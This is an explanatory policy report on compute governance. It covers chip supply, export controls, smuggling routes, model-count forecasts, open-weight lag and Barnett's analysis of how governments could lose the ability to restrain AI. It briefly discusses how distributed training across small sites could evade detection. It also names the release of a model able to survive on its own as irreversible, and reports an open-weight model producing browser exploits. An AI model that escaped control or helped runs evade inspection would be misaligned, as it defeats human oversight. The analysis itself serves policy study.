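Official talks are at a much earlier stage. In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI, with another exchange due by November, and agreed to set up the hotline for AI incidents. A hotline helps two governments avoid misunderstanding an accident, but it does not require either to count its chips.

Unofficial contacts go back further. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has held 14 rounds of talks on AI and international security with the Brookings Institution since October 2019. They have published three reports on terminology. Negotiators on Plan A would need shared definitions of a chip's speed, a training run and a dangerous capability before they could write down a ceiling. The talks have given some specialists on both sides practice at that kind of work.

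Neither side's public statements suggest that it yet prefers a tie. Trump objects that a slowdown would let China gain ground, which is how a leader would reason if he thought the United States was likely to win and the risk of catastrophe was small. Plan A's negotiators would also have to overcome the suspicion, expressed in *Global Times*, that pacing protects American dominance. They would need to show Beijing that equal ceilings and inspections would restrict American companies as much as Chinese ones.

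## Do a few companies and states still control the outcome?

A deal between the United States and China would achieve little if many others could build the same systems. Almost every regime described so far, from California's law to Plan A, assumes that they can't. That assumption has three parts: few firms make the chips, few companies train the most capable models, and few states can host those models or block them. By late 2026, the part about chips was still largely true, but the other two had become less true.

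### Who makes the chips

Nvidia supplies more AI computing power than any other company. Epoch AI estimates that it will ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. The TPU, which Google designs with Broadcom, ranks second by volume. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. At that rate, annual shipments would be 8 million, about a third of Nvidia's.

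Chip design is therefore spreading, but manufacturing is not. Both companies depend on TSMC in Taiwan to make their chips, and TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML for its most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuits on silicon. Only a few firms make high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the chip from sitting idle. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers it unlikely that anyone will soon make AI chips without today's enormous factories, because new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature.

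China's own production is small. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer, to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, but they are slower than Nvidia's and would provide only as much computing power as 880,000 Nvidia H100s. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's output, or 6% at the top of Epoch AI's range. American export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, so Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, fits about half as many transistors as TSMC into the same area.

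Memory is currently an even tighter limit. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times China's usable domestic supply in 2028, it would reach only about 11%. Huawei has relied on foreign parts until now. Engineers who took apart its best chip of 2025 found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

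China can still train large models despite being far behind. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. At 40% utilisation, the Huawei site would pass California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 36 days. Its less mature software would probably slow the run, but not enough to delay this for long.

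### Smuggled, licensed and rented chips

Foreign chips add a great deal to China's supply. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of China's total, were smuggled in, but this figure is uncertain because every method of counting smuggled chips is indirect. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' figures implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS thought the data were probably unreliable.

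Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that Chinese customs records show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 H100s at the price given earlier, $500,000 for sixteen. C4ADS (2026) identified three likely routes for restricted Nvidia chips, including direct purchases by universities and research institutes.

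The American government can change China's supply even more by changing its own rules. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited advanced chip exports to most of the world and controlled some models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The Trump administration withdrew it that May. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, and a January 2026 rule allowed officials to license such sales case by case. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) that the rule could permit sales of up to a million chips.

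An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same computing speed, so a million H200s would provide as much computing power as a million H100s. That is more than Huawei's entire output for 2026, and it would increase China's stock at the end of 2025, roughly two million H100-equivalents, by about half. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

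Policy then tightened again. By December, Nvidia had stopped selling H200s to China, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence act, which Congress has passed every year for half a century:

- The AI Overwatch Act would require licences for chips above one level of performance and ban sales to countries such as China above a higher one. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reported that a House committee approved it by 42 votes to 2.
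- The Chip Security Act would require a way to check whether exported chips have gone somewhere they shouldn't.
- The Match Act would restrict sales of chip-making equipment.

The Overwatch Act would also let Congress block a licence by joint resolution. But the president can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would usually need a two-thirds vote in each house to stop a sale the president wanted.

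The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the proposed chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays a congressman's account that Nvidia's staff privately told him they could track the chips. The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account.

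The Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department choose how to verify where chips are, whether by signals from the chip, inspections or a company's own statement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the inspections need only be "periodic", so a buyer who knew when inspectors were coming could move chips beforehand. The department would have a year to impose the requirement, and chips already in China would stay untracked. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* adds that manufacturers would have to report credible evidence of diversion. This duty would be light and could help investigators whichever method the department chose.

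A Chinese company can also rent chips abroad without importing any. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) describes a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November. The rule requires licences for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies.

The United States and a few allies can still restrict who gets advanced chips. But the US government loosened its controls and then tightened them again within two years. A treaty that depended on controlling supply would need a steadier policy.

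### How many models exceed the thresholds

By April 2025, developers had released about 30 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and two trained with more than 10²⁶, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025). The current numbers are harder to establish because outsiders often don't know how much compute a model's training used. A table Epoch AI published in May 2026 gives no training compute for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The European Commission should have a better count, since providers have to notify it of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

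Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would exceed each threshold. They assumed that the world's AI compute would grow about 4.1-fold a year and that developers would spend 30% to 40% of it on training models for release. They then divided that compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. An important unknown was the largest run's share of each year's training compute. If one run takes half, at most two developers can carry out a run of that size, but if it takes a twentieth, as many as 20 can. The researchers ran the forecast 1,000 times with different values.

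| By the end of | Above 10²⁵ FLOP, median (90% range) | Above 10²⁶ FLOP, median (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The method's ranges included the actual counts for 2020 to 2023, but this is weaker support than it sounds because Kumar and Manning used data from the same years to build it. The table also counts AI models rather than companies, and one company may release several a year. Some models will never come under American or European law because their developers offer them only elsewhere.

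A threshold can instead move with the frontier, for example by covering every new model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning found that this would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, so a regulator could plan its staffing. But using a moving threshold means assuming that a model's danger depends on how it compares with other models. If the largest run reached 10²⁸ FLOP, the rule would not cover a new model trained with 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, even though that is nine times California's threshold.

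### How far behind open-weight models are

Some of the most capable models don't appear in the table. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a little over half the European threshold. It scored 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The original GPT-4, from 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and scored 126. The European threshold therefore covers GPT-4 but not the more capable Kimi K2.5, unless the Commission uses its power to designate it.

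For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and estimated how recently it would plausibly have matched the best model of any kind. The lag averaged four months, or six if the open model had to score strictly higher than the model it was catching up with. In October 2025, Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months since 2023.

The true gap is probably wider. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder on the public tests. Leading companies also don't always release their best models. An analysis on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models?*, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The lag also depends on the skill, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyberattacks.

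Customers already treat many of these models as good enough. In July, Axios reported in *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can access hundreds of models. In August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that the newest of these open models could do many of the coding and agentic tasks (work a model carries out by itself in many steps) that had driven Anthropic's revenue growth.

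Distillation explains part of this progress, but researchers disagree about how much. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examined the smaller models that DeepSeek trained using its R1 model. Distillation reduced the compute needed by more than a hundredfold on one set of mathematics problems, but only severalfold on difficult science questions. The largest distilled model in the comparison, with 32 billion parameters, answered 62% of the science questions correctly, compared with R1's 72%. The smallest, with 1.5 billion, answered 34% correctly.

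Epoch AI guessed that distillation cuts the compute needed across a broad range of skills severalfold, but less than tenfold. It also doubted that distillation alone could teach a model to reason well, since that usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning. This is broadly consistent with IFP's estimate that Chinese companies recover about half of the American lead through distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, or fragments of text, about 25 times as many as researchers have needed to distil R1.

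### Which states can host or block a model

Few states can host the training of a frontier model, which may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Most of the world's AI chips are in American data centres, although the number in smaller countries is growing quickly. Running a finished model is much easier. Barnett notes that a few chips are enough, and that the parameters of the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Once a developer publishes a model, almost every state can host it, and so can a university or a criminal group.

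A government could order a company to switch off an AI service, but no state can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded copies. This matters more as open-weight models become capable of harm. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported on an experiment with GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model. Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, and the model used that code to work out how to attack browsers that didn't have the fix yet. It produced working attacks on six versions for about $1,000 each.

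### The falling cost of a capability

Even if developers kept every model secret, the compute needed to build a given capability would still fall. Barnett cites estimates that it falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The next table starts with a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. The last column shows how long 1,000 H100s, at 40% utilisation, would need to train a model with that capability three years from now.

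| Yearly improvement | After one year | After two years | After three years | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 107 days |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ | 13 days |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 19 minutes |

Today the same cluster would need about eight years. At the highest estimated rate, a single H100 could train the model in two weeks by the end of the period, which would end control through compute. The rate is poorly understood. Estimates differ by a factor of twenty, so a threshold that looks safe for a decade on one estimate may be useless in two years on another.

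Three other developments weaken a threshold on single training runs. A company can start from another developer's open-weight model and spend its own compute only on post-training, so its own run may stay far below any threshold. Some jurisdictions also count the original developer's compute, and others don't.

A threshold on training also misses what companies gain by running a finished model for longer. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, because newer hardware suits this work better. But Barnett points out that if a model needs a huge amount of inference to become dangerous, only large clusters can supply it, and inspectors may already be watching those.

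Training across distant sites makes a large run harder to find. To reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, a developer needs about 32,000 H100s. If it divided them among 20 sites without losing efficiency, each site would have 1,600 chips and draw about two megawatts. That is well below the ten megawatts at which the image-recognition program described earlier could spot a data centre. The run would still be illegal under a cap, but no single site would be large enough to reveal it.

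Frontier developers and smaller groups continue to publish research on training a model across separate clusters. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, which would make it harder for each one to hold its part of a large model. Internet providers could also look for the regular data exchanges that such training requires, though a skilled developer might disguise them.

### How governments could lose the option to stop

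Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which produced the draft treaty with a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. In *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, he asks whether governments could still restrain AI if they later decided to. He describes 15 ways they could lose that ability and judges how hard each would be to undo.

The most reversible developments are mostly political. Companies may gain influence over policy, states may refuse inspections, or governments may be unwilling to punish violations, but a change of leadership or a frightening event could reverse any of these. Chips spread across thousands of small owners would be hard to collect. Barnett rates five developments as almost impossible to reverse: better algorithms, new and more efficient kinds of AI, the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of such a model, and the release of a model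 that can survive on its own.

He puts the creation of such a model on the list because governments could not prove to each other that it was gone. Training produces many copies of a model on different chips, along with saved earlier versions, so a developer could hand over one copy and keep another. Inspectors would then need the more intrusive checks on inference that the draft treaty tries to avoid, including on clusters too small to fall under the rules on training. Barnett's definition of a dangerous model includes one that could substantially help build a more dangerous successor, so the point may be close.

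These problems also make one another worse. A better algorithm is more dangerous if there are untracked chips to run it on. If states refuse inspections, restrictions on research may fail too.

Barnett gives no date by which governments must act. He argues that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can predict what a model will be able to do before it exists, so governments may learn that they have passed a point of no return only afterwards. He therefore recommends preparing now:

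- find existing stocks of AI chips, enforce export controls, and require new chips to prove their location in order to work;
- discourage direct sales to small buyers, who could rent chips in large data centres instead;
- keep chip-making equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspections;
- pay for research on monitoring that could withstand attack by a state;
- require developers to report capabilities, incidents and chip holdings, and protect whistleblowers;
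- start exchanging information with China about data centres and AI capabilities.

None of these measures would stop anyone from training a model, and several would help enforce export controls even if governments never restrained AI. Barnett calls their costs relatively small, but they would burden some people more than others. A university that can't buy its own chips has to rent them from a cloud company, which can raise its prices or see what the university is running. Limiting chip ownership to a few companies would also strengthen the large companies that critics of pacing already distrust.

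The lack of a visible point of no return is a reason for governments to act early, but it doesn't determine how much they should spend. The same argument would have applied in 2020 and could apply in 2030. It is most convincing for cheap measures, such as recording where new chips go, because a government that skips them can't easily reconstruct the records later.

### How much time early control buys

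One reply to these worries is that the newest capabilities still take vast amounts of compute. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two leading Chinese developers, combined. Epoch AI considered three ways for smaller companies to make up such a gap. They could invent better algorithms, but larger companies have more chips for experiments, and some inventions save more compute in larger models. They could copy their rivals' methods, but the rivals would move on while they trained a new model. They could use distillation, but that only narrows the gap. Epoch AI concluded that smaller companies probably can't make up a tenfold disadvantage.

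If this is right, a government that controls the few largest developers controls the first appearance of a new capability. Others will get the capability later, and how much later depends on how they get it. A company with a tenth of the compute, relying on better algorithms alone, would need 2.1 years to match today's frontier if algorithmic efficiency improves threefold each year, or 1.3 years if it improves sixfold. Open-weight models have trailed the frontier by only about four to eight months, probably because their developers learn a great deal from the leaders.

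Keeping models and methods private might therefore gain more time than slowing the leaders while they kept publishing. Such secrecy conflicts with Plan A, which would make AI research public so that outsiders could check it.

Even a half-year lead over open-weight models is useful if people are ready to use it. When a closed model can first find a new class of software flaw, defenders have perhaps six months to repair their systems before an open-weight model can find it too. The early access in Trump's June order would help them do this. A yearly audit like the one Illinois requires might come too late, because an open-weight equivalent could appear between audits.

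### Which stages can cope with more developers

Reporting still works when the number of developers grows. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that developers will release about 48 new models above 10²⁵ FLOP during 2028, roughly one a week. An office with a modest staff could read that many reports. If one developer in twenty fails to file, the government still gets 95% of the information. The missing developer may be the most dangerous one, but the other reports are still useful.

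Audits take more work, and there may not be enough qualified people to do them. Governments could make developers pay for them and limit them to the 15 or so new models a year within a factor of ten of the frontier. Epoch AI has warned that regulators who use a compute threshold must either handle a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. Raising it keeps the work manageable, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it. A regulator could ease this conflict by asking for short reports above a low, fixed threshold and reserving audits for models that are near the frontier or do unusually well in tests.

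Duties that depend on test results work less well for open-weight models. A company that serves its model from its own data centres can add safeguards or withdraw the model after a bad test result. The developer of an open-weight model can do this only before publishing the weights, so the test has to come first.

Caps and bans weaken most as more developers become able to break them, because one violation may defeat their purpose. If each developer able to exceed a cap has a 95% chance of obeying it, independently of the others, the chance that all of them obey is 77% with five developers and 36% with twenty. A cap meant only to slow progress can still work if the violator is far behind, but a ban on superintelligence fails if even one developer builds it.

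A higher cap keeps the number of potential violators small at first. But governments would have to keep lowering it as algorithms improved, and each reduction would bring in more developers and smaller clusters that are harder for inspectors to detect.
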